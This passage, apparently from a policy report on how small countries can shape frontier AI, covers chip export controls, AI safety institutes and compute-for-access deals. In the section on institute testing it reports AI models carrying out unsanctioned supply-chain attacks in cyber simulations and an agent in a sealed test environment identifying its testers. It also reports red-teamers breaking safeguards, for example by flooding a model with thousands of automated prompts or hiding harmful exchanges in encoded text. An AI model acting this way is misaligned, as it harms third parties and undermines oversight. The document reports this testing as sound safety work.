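The Dutch decisions affected frontier AI in China, where developers have had to manage with fewer and weaker domestic chips. The 2019 decision made a real difference because the United States apparently had no legal means to stop the sale. By 2024 the United States could block sales of some of the machines itself, so the Netherlands was mostly deciding which government would do it. In both years the Netherlands was pursuing an aim that Washington had set.

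The latest dispute concerns the MATCH Act, a US bill from April 2026. It would give allies 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing advanced chipmaking tools in China, after which the US Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) would allow 240 days, with one possible 60-day extension, but would let the United States claim authority over equipment with any controlled American content.

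The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, went to Washington in June to argue against the bill, and called it "exceptional" to be taking Dutch concerns to Congress (The Star, *The Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs*, 2026). In early December a Democratic senator said Congress might postpone the bill until 2027 because it was too broad (IO+, *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027*, 2026). Dutch lobbying may have contributed, but so may objections from others, including the European Commission.

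Chinese memory makers have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), so a Dutch ban on new sales to China would take a long time to hurt them. If ASML stopped servicing machines in China, the share of usable chips would start to fall within 12 to 18 months. AllMind's *What is MATCH Act and what it means for ASML?* cites a Bank of America estimate that a full ban on the relevant sales and services would cost ASML 14–15% of its revenue. On 2025 revenue of €32.7 billion, that is about €400 million a month, or roughly €5–7 billion before the lack of servicing badly hurt Chinese factories. ASML could recover some of this by selling the machines elsewhere, but Chinese retaliation would add to the loss.

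### Nexperia and China's response

Nexperia is a Dutch company that makes simple chips for cars and electronics, not AI chips. Its case is the best recent example of a government seizing control of a supplier and the other side retaliating.

Nexperia's owner is Wingtech, a Chinese electronics group. In late September 2025 the Dutch economy minister used an emergency law from 1952, the Goods Availability Act, to gain a veto over major decisions at Nexperia. The government feared that Wingtech's founder, who also ran Nexperia, was moving the Dutch company's technology and production out of Europe. Days later an Amsterdam court suspended him as chief executive and took control of Nexperia's shares away from Wingtech.

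China responded in early October by barring Nexperia's Chinese operations from exporting. The ban was powerful because about 70% of Nexperia's shipments came from one plant in Dongguan, where workers package and test the chips, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). Carmakers in several countries warned that they might have to halt production. In November, China began allowing exports again, and the Dutch minister suspended the order less than two months after issuing it. The court's measures stayed in place.

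Nexperia's European side had meanwhile stopped sending wafers to Dongguan. The Chinese side began looking for other suppliers before the end of 2025, and by September 2026, less than a year later, it had largely rebuilt its supply chain for these ordinary chips.

The lawsuits have lasted longer. A Chinese court froze up to 2.14 billion yuan (roughly $300 million) of Nexperia's assets, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese court freezes $381m of Nexperia assets in Wingtech case* (2026). Wingtech is also demanding 8 billion yuan in damages from Nexperia and others, according to China Daily's *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia* (2026). In November 2026 the Dutch court ordered Wingtech not to interfere while court-appointed officials looked for investors, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026).

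The Dutch authorities had legal control of the company, but China controlled the plant that finished most of its products. If a small country's leading supplier finishes its goods abroad, the country that hosts the finishing plant may have the stronger position.

### Why the leverage is weaker than the market share suggests

The American foreign direct product rule can restrict a sale between two other countries. Suppose a Finnish company sells a machine to a Chinese factory that makes advanced chips. The machine never enters the United States, but like almost every modern machine, it contains a control chip made with American technology. If the rule covers that type of machine, the Finnish company may need an American licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the rule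 to chipmaking equipment in this way. A separate rule, based on how much of a machine is American-made, did not cover the EUV machine in 2019.

Both rules can block exports but can't force a country to export. They mainly weaken a small country's position towards China, because it can't promise Chinese buyers a supply that Washington may forbid. Mutual dependence limits its leverage over the United States. ASML makes light sources for its machines in San Diego, so if a Dutch government threatened to withhold the machines, the US government could stop their production.

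The company's interests can also differ from the state's. China provided 33% of ASML's revenue in 2025, and ASML expected about 20% in 2026, according to Caixin Global. When news of possible new American controls broke in July 2024, ASML lost $43 billion in market value in a day. Its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, has argued that if ASML stops servicing machines in China, it will no longer know where they are or what their owners use them for. This may be true, but it also serves ASML's interest in continued sales. A government needs the company's knowledge of its customers, their stocks and their alternatives, but it can't expect neutral advice from the company. The problem is worse in a country of five million, where one company may provide a large part of exports and tax revenue.

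Restricting an input can also speed up the development of substitutes. After Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korea built up its own producers, as Liu recounts. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, says that limits on sales will push Chinese rivals to build their own tools faster. Dassen has an obvious interest in that argument, but the Japanese and Nexperia cases support it. Substitutes take longer to develop for the products that are hardest to make. China has been unable to buy EUV machines since 2019, and seven years later ASML was still the only company selling them.

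### Open threats or quiet bargains

Brookings warned in September 2026 against treating these positions "as instruments of pressure". The American industry depends on European, Japanese and South Korean equipment, materials and memory, and Brookings wants that dependence to make both sides more careful. It thinks a threat would provoke the confrontation that middle powers should avoid. It also thinks even a cautious coalition might face conditions on chip licences, stricter terms for cloud services, tariffs on semiconductors or pressure through security ties.

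Others are more willing to use chokepoints as bargaining power. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) considers them valuable in almost every future. They matter most if AI advances quickly and the best models stay far ahead of cheap or open ones, because the United States would then have both the means and a reason to restrict access. Chatham House advises countries to offer developers specialised capabilities in exchange for guaranteed long-term access. Leicht went further in the interview with 80,000 Hours. He thinks that if middle powers tried to build a frontier model together, they would have to threaten to restrict supplies such as ASML's machines and South Korean memory to keep getting American chips, though he doesn't expect such a project to happen.

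The Dutch record weakly supports Brookings. The Netherlands made its gains through licensing changes and negotiation. It has never openly threatened to withhold machines from the United States or its allies, so nobody knows how such a threat would end. The case for caution is stronger for a country of five or ten million people, because an American tariff could seriously damage its economy while costing American consumers almost nothing.

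Most of these proposals are also about access. A government that wants to shape development would do better to ask for something that costs the buyer little. In the credible example above, the buyer stands to lose $4.4 billion. It should grant a $500 million demand if it thinks the chance that the supplier will carry out the threat is above about 11%. For a $5 million demand, a chance of about 0.1% is enough. Giving a testing institute early access to a few models might cost that little, and the supplier's government would hardly need to make an explicit threat to get it.

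### Searching for a chokepoint at home

Chatham House recommends that governments audit their supply chains for specialist niches and then concentrate investment on one or two. For the audit, a small country can adapt a test from the amended MATCH Act, under which US agencies are to determine whether any country of concern, such as China, makes a type of equipment in high volume and with capabilities comparable to the market leader's. The small country can check whether any other country makes comparable versions of its own products in high volume.

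The bill also suggests where to look. Besides whole machines, it names parts such as optics, lasers, radio-frequency power generators and the electrostatic chucks that hold a wafer in place. Trade statistics often lump such parts together with ordinary machinery, so officials would have to ask companies directly. An audit could go like this:

1. List the domestic companies that sell to chipmakers, to toolmakers such as ASML, or to the toolmakers' own suppliers.
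2. Ask their customers how long they would need to approve another supplier and how much stock they hold. The companies themselves may exaggerate how indispensable they are.
3. Find out who owns each company, where the last production step takes place, and which American parts or software it uses.
4. Estimate the holding time and the buyer's loss, with retaliation included.

Liu names some candidates in countries of about ten million people. Sweden's Sivers Semiconductors makes lasers and Israel's Tower Semiconductor makes wafers for components that use light to move data in advanced AI chips. An audit would have to establish whether customers could buy these elsewhere. In Austria, IMS Nanofabrication makes machines that write the master patterns for the most advanced chips. This skill is about as scarce as a small country could hope for, but the American company Intel bought IMS years ago.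 Vietnam, a much larger country, hopes to raise its share of the world's chip packaging and testing services from 1% to 8% in ten years. That could be very good business, but customers could still use the suppliers of the other 92%.

Most audits of small countries will find no credible niche. Suppose a country has twenty candidate products, and each has an independent 30% chance of meeting each of the four conditions for a credible niche. Each product then has a 0.8% chance of meeting all four, and the country has about a 15% chance of finding at least one that does. At 20% per condition, the country's chance falls to 3%. These percentages are invented, and higher ones would improve the odds, but known cases are rare. The debate over the MATCH Act has been mainly about the Netherlands and Japan, although the act would apply to any ally that makes chokepoint equipment. An audit needs only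 a few analysts for a few months, so it is still worth doing as long as the ministry that orders it is willing to publish the results even if it finds nothing.

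## Testing models, researching safety and verifying agreements

A country without a chokepoint can still employ people who know how to test AI models. Several governments have set up AI safety or security institutes to do this. The UK's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, is one of the largest and best funded.

### How an institute tests a model

The work goes roughly like this:

1. The developer lets the institute use a model, sometimes before release. In 2025 the AI Security Institute examined a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.
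2. Testers measure what the model can do. One test is a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours.
3. A "red team" attacks the safeguards. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four experts asking a chatbot how to make anthrax. It refused, so they bombarded it with thousands of automated prompts until it answered.
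4. The institute tells the developer what it found. The developer tries to fix the problem and reports back.
5. The institute publishes some results and shares others only with companies and government agencies.

The institute can test only what the developer gives it. Its researchers don't learn how the developer trained the model, so they can show that it does something dangerous more easily than they can explain why.

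Staff are expensive. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Britain's AI minister, Narayan (2026), said the institute had over a hundred technical experts. Apart from senior leaders, they earn up to £145,000 a year, and many turned down much higher pay at AI companies.

Testing also takes a lot of compute. An AI agent allowed to work for longer often solves tasks it would otherwise fail, so a test that uses little compute can make a dangerous model look safe. The institute warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

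Finally, the institute needs secure premises and networks, because the tests themselves can cause harm. The unsanctioned actions it reported in July 2026 happened during its own cyber testing. Anthropic's Mythos 5 pursued a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that other people install. A few months earlier, an AI agent in a sealed test environment at the AI Security Institute had worked out the institute's name and the identity of a human operator. The institute has since tightened its security but says more work remains.

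The UK government had committed £360 million to the institute by May 2026. In October it announced another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The yearly budget is less clear. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported a pledge of £240 million in the 2025 spending review, which set day-to-day budgets for three years. That suggests £80 million a year, or £120 million if the October money covers the same period. The institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was due to receive about $10 million in 2026.

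### What developers changed after a test

By December 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 frontier models, and testers could still bypass every model's safeguards, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025).

The clearest evidence that developers respond to testing comes from their own accounts. In September 2025, OpenAI wrote that the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Some led to engineering fixes and further training of the classifiers, the smaller models that screen for dangerous requests. The same month, Anthropic wrote that government testers had found a way to hide harmful exchanges in encoded text. It redesigned its safeguards to counter that whole class of attack instead of blocking the one example.

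These were changes to the companies' decisions about models, the highest of the four levels of influence, but they were modest. Neither company said it had delayed or cancelled a release. Both had an interest in looking cooperative, but they described specific flaws and repairs, which is stronger evidence than most claims of influence have.

The trend in the institute's own results is weaker evidence. The trade magazine Computer Weekly reported that the institute's red team took minutes to find a universal jailbreak (a method that defeats a model's safety rules across many requests) in an earlier generation of models, and that this rose to several hours over successive generations. Government testing probably helped, but developers have their own red teams and would have improved their safeguards anyway.

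Anthropic's decision in April 2026 not to release its Mythos model publicly is not good evidence of the institute's influence. The institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to the model, and specialists widely cited its findings, but it published them six days after Anthropic announced the decision.

### Access without a right to it

The UK institute has no regulatory power. In September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did, but it could not order OpenAI to act on the finding. Narayan compared today's task with that of Britain's factory inspectorate, which began in 1833 with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Those inspectors could enter a mill without the owner's invitation and punish offences. The institute has many more staff, but it cannot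 enter a company uninvited or punish offences.

Most other countries are in the same position. None of the non-EU jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied requires developers to have their models evaluated.

So access depends on developers' goodwill. A British minister told parliament in June 2026 that developers respect the institute and "that is why it has early access", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. Access may also depend on the US government. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that the institute was evaluating the latest models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government". This doesn't prove that the Americans had to agree, but such a requirement would be unsurprising after the June directive against foreign access. If Britain needs US consent, a country of six million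 will certainly need it too.

An institute without powers can still reach people who have them. The UK institute is now part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Computer Weekly. Its directors wrote to the prime minister at the end of November, in the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). In *De ved mest om AI-sikkerhed i verden*, the Danish journalist Fischer-Nielsen (2026) called the letter ominous and reported that a new advance had sped up AI development, so that the people behind it risked losing control. It is too early to tell what the letter will change. The director of an institute in Estonia or Iceland could probably reach the prime minister more easily, but that prime minister could do much less about an American developer.

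American law could strengthen testers' position. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed requiring frontier developers to accept outside testing and evaluators inside their labs. He also proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If six developers each took ten resident evaluators, that alone would require 60 people, more than half the UK institute's technical staff. Few people in the world can do this work, so any that a small country had trained would be in demand.

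However, Congress hasn't passed such a law, and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". American agencies might also require evaluators who work inside a lab to be American citizens. A small country would have a better chance of supplying tests for those evaluators to run than of placing its own staff in a lab.

An institute can test open-weight models without anyone's permission. In 2026 the UK institute found that leading open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. An institute with no agreements can therefore develop its methods on models with nearly current capabilities, and show a closed developer a working test instead of a plan for one. Its findings will come too late to affect the release of the open models it tested, but their developers can use them for the next version.

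### What Singapore copied

In 2024 Singapore, which has about six million people, made the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University its AI safety institute rather than trying to build a small version of the UK's. The centre had opened two years earlier with S$50 million (under $40 million) of public money. A university centre can recruit researchers and students who would not join a ministry. It is also further from the national security agencies, which makes classified work harder but may reassure foreign partners.

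Singapore has specialised partly in testing models across languages. In 2025 it led a joint test with Japan in which institutes from several countries put the same kinds of harmful request to two models in ten languages, including Malay, Telugu and Kiswahili. Native speakers checked the answers, because automated graders make mistakes that only a speaker notices. Safeguards were generally somewhat weaker outside English. A later exercise tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks.

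These exercises took place within what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in 2024 with ten members. Singapore was the only member with fewer than ten million people. The EU is a single member, so Estonia and the Netherlands take part through it. The network met in San Diego in December 2025 and in Seoul in the summer of 2026 to work out good practice in evaluation.

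The network mainly helps a small institute by letting it divide up work with other members and learn methods that would take years to develop alone. It does not provide pre-release access to models, so members negotiate that themselves. The joint tests have changed how institutes work, but there is little public evidence that any frontier developer has added one of them to its own pre-release checks.

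Singapore also hosts large American and Chinese technology companies (RSIS, *The Strategic Use of Artificial Intelligence by Small States*, 2025) and has kept working relations with both, an advantage few countries can copy. An institute there has a better chance of testing models from both countries than one in a NATO member state.

### What $20 million a year buys

Suppose a country of five million people gives its institute $20 million a year. That is $4 per head, a serious commitment given that the UK's $107–161 million comes to roughly $2 per head. Paying someone the UK institute's top salary of about $195,000 would cost roughly $250,000 with pension and employer's taxes.

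| Item | Cost per year | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | $10 million | 40 people at $250,000 |
| Other staff | $1.5 million | 10 people for security, law and relations with developers, at $150,000 |
| Compute | $4 million | Use of models, or the institute's own chips |
| Premises | $1.5 million | Secure offices and isolated networks |
| Grants and training | $3 million | Outside research, fellowships and courses |

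The institute would run out of compute first. If one attempt at a long hacking task costs $500, running 50 tasks ten times each costs $250,000 per model, so an annual budget of $4 million would cover sixteen models. If agents need ten times as much compute to show their full abilities, it would cover only one. The same $4 million could instead buy 128 of Nvidia's H100 chips to run open-weight models, at the 2025 price of about $500,000 for sixteen.

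A small country's testing institute can save money by using free software. The UK institute gives away its testing platform, Inspect, and a newer tool that stops a test once the result is precise enough. Developers could also provide free use of their models. OpenAI and Anthropic are offering up to £200 million in model credits to a new British laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, twice what the government is paying for it. But a testing institute that accepted credits on that scale would depend on the companies it is supposed to judge.

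Nobody publishes a total for public spending on frontier AI testing. A rough estimate adds the British and American figures to a guess of $50 million for everyone else. Canada, for example, has promised C$50 million over five years. The small country's share would then be:

$20 million ÷ ($107 million + $10 million + $50 million + $20 million) ≈ 11%

The share is 8% with the higher British figure of $161 million, which uses the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Even if the guess for other countries is $100 million too low, the share is 6–7%.

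This work is the best answer so far to the argument that small countries are too marginal to matter, because a small country can be a large contributor to it. But providing a tenth of the spending doesn't guarantee a tenth of the influence, since a developer in a hurry may cooperate with one or two institutes and ignore the rest.

### Choosing a specialty

The UK institute works on cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, manipulation of people and the behaviour of models that may resist control. A small institute with 40 technical staff could be among the strongest groups in the world on one problem if all of them worked on it, whereas dividing them among these four areas would create teams of ten that would mostly repeat British work.

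Testing models in the national language may not be the best choice for a small country's institute, though it is the obvious one. A Finnish or Estonian institute has native speakers, and few others will test those languages carefully. But frontier models now translate well enough for a developer to produce a rough Estonian version of any test within minutes. The institute would have to find problems that translation misses, such as those involving local slang or dangerous requests that sound harmless to outsiders.

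An institute could specialise in an industry instead. Norway could let testers attack copies of the control systems used on ships and oil platforms, and Estonia could do the same with its digital public services. AI developers can't easily build such test sites. But the results may be more useful to the operators of those systems than to the developers. The testing would then help the country cope with AI's effects more than it would influence how AI is developed.

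Test results are most likely to affect a model's release when they concern severe risks, because developers' own safety policies attach conditions to dangerous biological, chemical and cyber abilities. Britain and the United States already work on these risks, but some areas still have room for other countries. Spiez Laboratory in Switzerland and VERIFIN in Finland analyse samples for the international body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. Their chemists could judge whether a model's chemical advice would work, which most AI testers can't do. These experts are hard to replace and already publicly funded, so specialising in chemical testing would probably come closer to a credible niche than setting up a general institute.

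### Research grants and people

Tests reveal problems that nobody yet knows how to fix, so institutes also fund research. In February 2026, the UK institute's Alignment Project, which supports work on making AI systems do what people intend, announced 60 grants and £27 million in total funding. If the grants used the whole sum, they averaged £450,000. The $3 million line in the example budget would pay for about five such grants a year.

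Five grants could matter if they go to questions that large funders neglect. Otherwise, the country could pay into a shared fund like the Alignment Project, which would save it the cost of choosing projects but give it little say over the topics. Research also has an advantage over testing because nobody needs a developer's permission to publish a good method, although methods that work only with access to a frontier model are hard to create outside the developer's own lab.

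Training people raises an awkward question for a small country: the best of them may leave. Whether that is a loss depends on who would otherwise do each job. The values in this example are invented:

| Job | Value of the researcher's work | Value if the next-best candidate did it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's safety team abroad | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Home institute with model access | 40 | 20 | 20 |
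| Home institute without model access | 8 | 4 | 4 |

The job abroad is the most valuable, but a famous developer can choose from many strong applicants, so the researcher adds more at home if the institute has access to models. If the developer's next-best candidate were worth only 70, moving would be better, because the researcher would add 30 by moving and 20 by staying. A brilliant researcher with unusual ideas should probably go, while a competent tester whom the home government trusts should probably stay, unless the institute has nothing worthwhile to test.

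People also move the other way. Xander Davies, an American who leads the UK institute's red team, chose it over a technology job in San Francisco. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) described a staff "drawn from around the world". They came for serious work and good access, and a small country without those can't expect to attract them with a patriotic appeal or a slightly higher salary.

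A government could fund researchers to spend two years at a developer or a large foreign institute and ask them to come back and work at home for three. If each fellowship costs $150,000 and half the fellows return, the government spends $300,000 per returning researcher, little more than the cost of employing a tester for a year. Fellows who stay abroad may still help, since someone inside a developer who knows and trusts the home institute may be its best chance of getting early access.

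### Checking an agreement on AI

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI training, each would want proof that the other was complying. Verification means collecting that proof. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, describe one of the most detailed schemes. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Other agreements might set quite different limits, but the checks would be similar:

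1. Each country declares its AI chips and where they are. The others compare the list with sales records, electricity use, intelligence and tips from whistleblowers.
2. Inspectors track new chips from the factory, which is feasible because so few factories make them.
3. Owners move large groups of chips into monitored data centres. Elsewhere nobody may keep more than the equivalent of sixteen H100s together.
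4. Inspectors visit the data centres and check that the declared chips are there.
5. They find out what the chips are doing, above all whether they are training a new model or running an existing one. Inspectors would at first need continuous physical access, until chips had tamper-resistant monitoring built in.

Arithmetic explains why the limit is as low as sixteen chips. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ calculations a second at best and perhaps half that in practice, so sixteen of them perform about 8 × 10¹⁵ a second. At that speed, a secret training run would take four years to reach 10²⁴ calculations. A data centre with 100,000 such chips, if it used them equally well, would take under six hours.

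A small team of inspectors can check a large number of chips by sampling them. Suppose a data centre declares 100,000 chips and its owner has secretly moved 1,000 of them elsewhere. If inspectors look for 300 chips chosen at random from the declared list, they have a 95% chance of discovering that at least one is missing.

Checking use is much harder. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit suggested that developers save copies of a model's weights at intervals during training. Inspectors could then rerun a short stretch of the training and see whether they arrive at the next copy. But the inspectors would have to handle the weights and the training data, which are among the developer's most valuable secrets. American and Chinese developers would not hand these to inspectors from the other country.

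*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) notes that producing evidence all signatories trust can be difficult even when the rule is clear. A neutral state could help by hosting a secure laboratory where both sides' technicians watch the rerun and nobody takes anything home. It could also train inspectors, or develop the equipment and let both governments take it apart to look for hidden functions. Austria, with about nine million people, already hosts the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. But the people who design the inspections have more influence over what an agreement can require than the country that hosts the organisation.

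The great powers might not want a neutral inspector. Scher and colleagues' scheme gives special weight to the efforts of the United States and China to verify compliance themselves, and both would surely trust their own intelligence services first. A neutral team would then be most useful where those services disagree, or where a government needs evidence it can show to others without exposing its spies. It would probably also face competition, since the UK has promised to support its own verification industry.

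### The seismic precedent

Sweden and Norway did something similar for nuclear weapons. The 1963 test ban treaty left out underground explosions, partly because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how to verify a ban on them. Distant stations can record the seismic waves from an underground explosion, but earthquakes produce similar waves, and scientists needed better instruments and methods to tell the two apart.

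In 1968 Norway agreed with the United States to build NORSAR, a large group of seismometers in the south of the country. By the early 1970s it had 22 clusters spread over an area about 100 kilometres across. Combining their signals made faint, distant explosions stand out from background noise. Sweden's defence research institute opened a seismic station at Hagfors in 1969.

Sweden then worked to make the data usable by everyone. At the disarmament talks in Geneva in 1976, it proposed an international group of scientific experts. A Swede, Ola Dahlman, later chaired the group, and a Norwegian, Frode Ringdal, was its scientific secretary. The experts designed a worldwide network and tested it in 1984, in 1991 and from 1995, with countries on both sides of the Cold War exchanging measurements.

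Negotiators finished the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, 28 years after the NORSAR agreement and 20 years after the Swedish proposal. Its monitoring system built on the experts' design. The treaty is still not in force because several countries that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not, but the monitoring system already operates and has detected North Korea's nuclear tests.

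The two countries' influence reached the level of an adopted procedure. They probably didn't cause the treaty, which became possible when the Cold War ended and the nuclear powers wanted it. But by then the negotiators had a tested system ready, and without one they might have spent years arguing about whether verification could work.

A country hoping to repeat this with AI would face two disadvantages. The first is that AI verification depends much more on the inspected country's cooperation. Seismic waves cross borders whether or not a government consents. Satellites can spot a large data centre, but nobody can tell from outside what its chips are calculating. The second is that there is less time. Governments could wait 28 years for a test ban, but AI chips and training methods change so quickly that equipment designed for today's data centres may be useless within five years.

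Norway was also not fully independent. It was a NATO member, and the United States paid for much of NORSAR because it wanted to know about Soviet tests whether or not there was a treaty. The instruments were useful for studying earthquakes too. A small country that starts on AI verification now should look for similar uses that don't depend on a treaty. For example, the US government might pay for a reliable way to prove that exported chips are still in the data centre named in their export licence, and inspectors could later use the same method to check a declaration.

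## Hosting data centres, investing capital and bargaining for access

An institute can test a closed model only while its developer and the US government let foreigners use it. Hospitals, banks and ministries outside the United States depend on the same permission. In June 2026 the US government withdrew that permission for two models in one evening, and governments that had treated frontier AI as an ordinary purchase began to worry about losing access.

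### The June 2026 suspension

The two models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, share one underlying model. Fable 5 came with strong safeguards and was open to everyone. Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) give the sequence:

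| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models. |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm in Washington | Anthropic receives the directive and suspends both models for all users. |
| 26 June | The US government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. |
| 30 June | The US government lifts the controls. |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access. |

The directive barred all foreign nationals from access, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The letter didn't explain the security concern in detail. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter.

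Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that much weaker models could do the same, but it still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. It also promised the US government earlier access to future models, and staff and compute to test them.

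This was influence at the highest of the four levels. A government made a developer withdraw and change a model within three weeks, using legal authority that no small country has over an American company. The UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release, but British users lost access like everyone else.

Americans lost access too, because Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Their loss of access may have shortened the suspension. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, tells companies to consider whether they need nationality-based controls. A developer with such controls could shut out only foreigners next time, and its American customers would have little reason to complain.

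The episode also involved OpenAI, which was asked to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

### Trading compute for access

An access agreement secures a country's use of frontier models in return for something the developer or its government wants. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht said the best general version so far trades compute for access. The host country builds data centres for inference (running trained models for users) because developers are short of inference capacity. In return, the developer promises to offer new models in the host's market on the same terms as in the US commercial market. Leicht thinks an offer of about a gigawatt within one to two years could probably win such a deal.

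A host country can offer power, land, permits and sometimes finance, but speed seems to matter most. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) models the finances of a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries. At an American site, a year's delay would cost the owner $543 million over the site's life, while doubling the price of electricity would cost $441 million. The time from approval to first operation ranges from 22 months in the United Arab Emirates to 42 in Germany. The model is tentative because much of the relevant data is secret, but its results should encourage some small countries. Finland, with under six million people, ranks among the top four for returns.

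Faster permits cost a government much less than cheap power or tax breaks, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues advise governments not to subsidise such a lucrative industry. Grid connections are harder to provide. New data centres in the Netherlands can wait up to ten years for one, so the Dutch government has little to offer as a host, however much leverage ASML gives it.

The terms a host might ask for differ a great deal in how well it could enforce them:

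| Term | Who has to deliver it | What the host can do if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| New models on the same day and at the same price as in the United States | The developer | Claim damages, unless US law forbade the sale |
| A reserved share of the site's compute | The site's owner | Enforce it in local courts, since the chips are in the country |
| Notice before the developer withdraws a model | The developer | Claim damages, but a directive like the one in June takes effect at once |
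| Early access for a testing institute | The developer, perhaps with US consent | Very little, since a court would struggle to put a price on a missed test |
| Exemption from US restrictions | The US government | Nothing except diplomacy |

Reserved compute is the easiest term to enforce, but it doesn't include a frontier model. It would still be useful if the country were cut off, because hospitals and ministries could run open-weight models on the reserved chips.

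Leicht would rather countries made deals with developers than with Washington. He cites the UK's technology agreement with the United States, into which American negotiators brought food safety standards in December 2025. A developer that has promised equal access in writing and needs the host's data centres would have its own reason to lobby for an exemption. That seems plausible, but developers can be unreliable too. OpenAI pulled back from its part of the British plans, citing copyright and energy prices.

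Leicht also calls the Fable suspension a "red herring". Nobody had access to Fable 5, so Anthropic would not have broken a promise of equal treatment. But some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 from 26 June while foreign partners and some American ones were still waiting. Leicht concedes that compute alone won't secure a model as sensitive as Mythos. The host's companies and agencies would also have to meet American security standards, including on ties to China. A country of five million would have only a few banks and grid operators to bring up to those standards.

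### What Norway and the UAE received

OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway* announced a 230-megawatt data centre at Narvik in northern Norway, with a target of 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026. The country's attractions were hydropower, low energy prices and a cool climate. The cloud company Nscale and the Norwegian investor Aker, the expected owners, would "work to provide priority access" for Norwegian start-ups and researchers. This access covered compute but not OpenAI's models. OpenAI itself offered only to explore ways of working with the government.

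OpenAI never signed for the capacity at Stargate Norway. It had planned to take about half the site and will now lease capacity through Microsoft, as Techzine's *OpenAI scales back Stargate in Europe; Microsoft fills the gap* reported. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026) reported in April that Microsoft would rent 30,000 more chips at the site, on top of an earlier $6.2 billion commitment. The rental starts in 2027, according to ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?*.

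Norway still gets its data centre, but Microsoft is now the intermediary between the site's owners and OpenAI. If the government asked for equal access to OpenAI's models, OpenAI could reply that its contract is with Microsoft. A host country that wants something from an AI developer should make it a condition of the permit or grid connection before construction starts.

The UAE offered much more. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* described a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026, and Emirati investment in OpenAI's American data centres. According to The Decoder, the Abu Dhabi company G42 pays for the cluster, while OpenAI and Oracle operate it. In return, the UAE got nationwide access to ChatGPT and, through an agreement with the Trump administration, permission to import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year. Leicht thinks the UAE lacked the leverage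 to ask for more, because even the chip exports were contentious in Washington.

In its announcement, OpenAI didn't promise the UAE access to future models on the same day as American customers, or a role in testing them. This is discouraging for smaller hosts. Although the UAE has only about eleven million people, its state funds could arguably pay for a frontier developer on their own.

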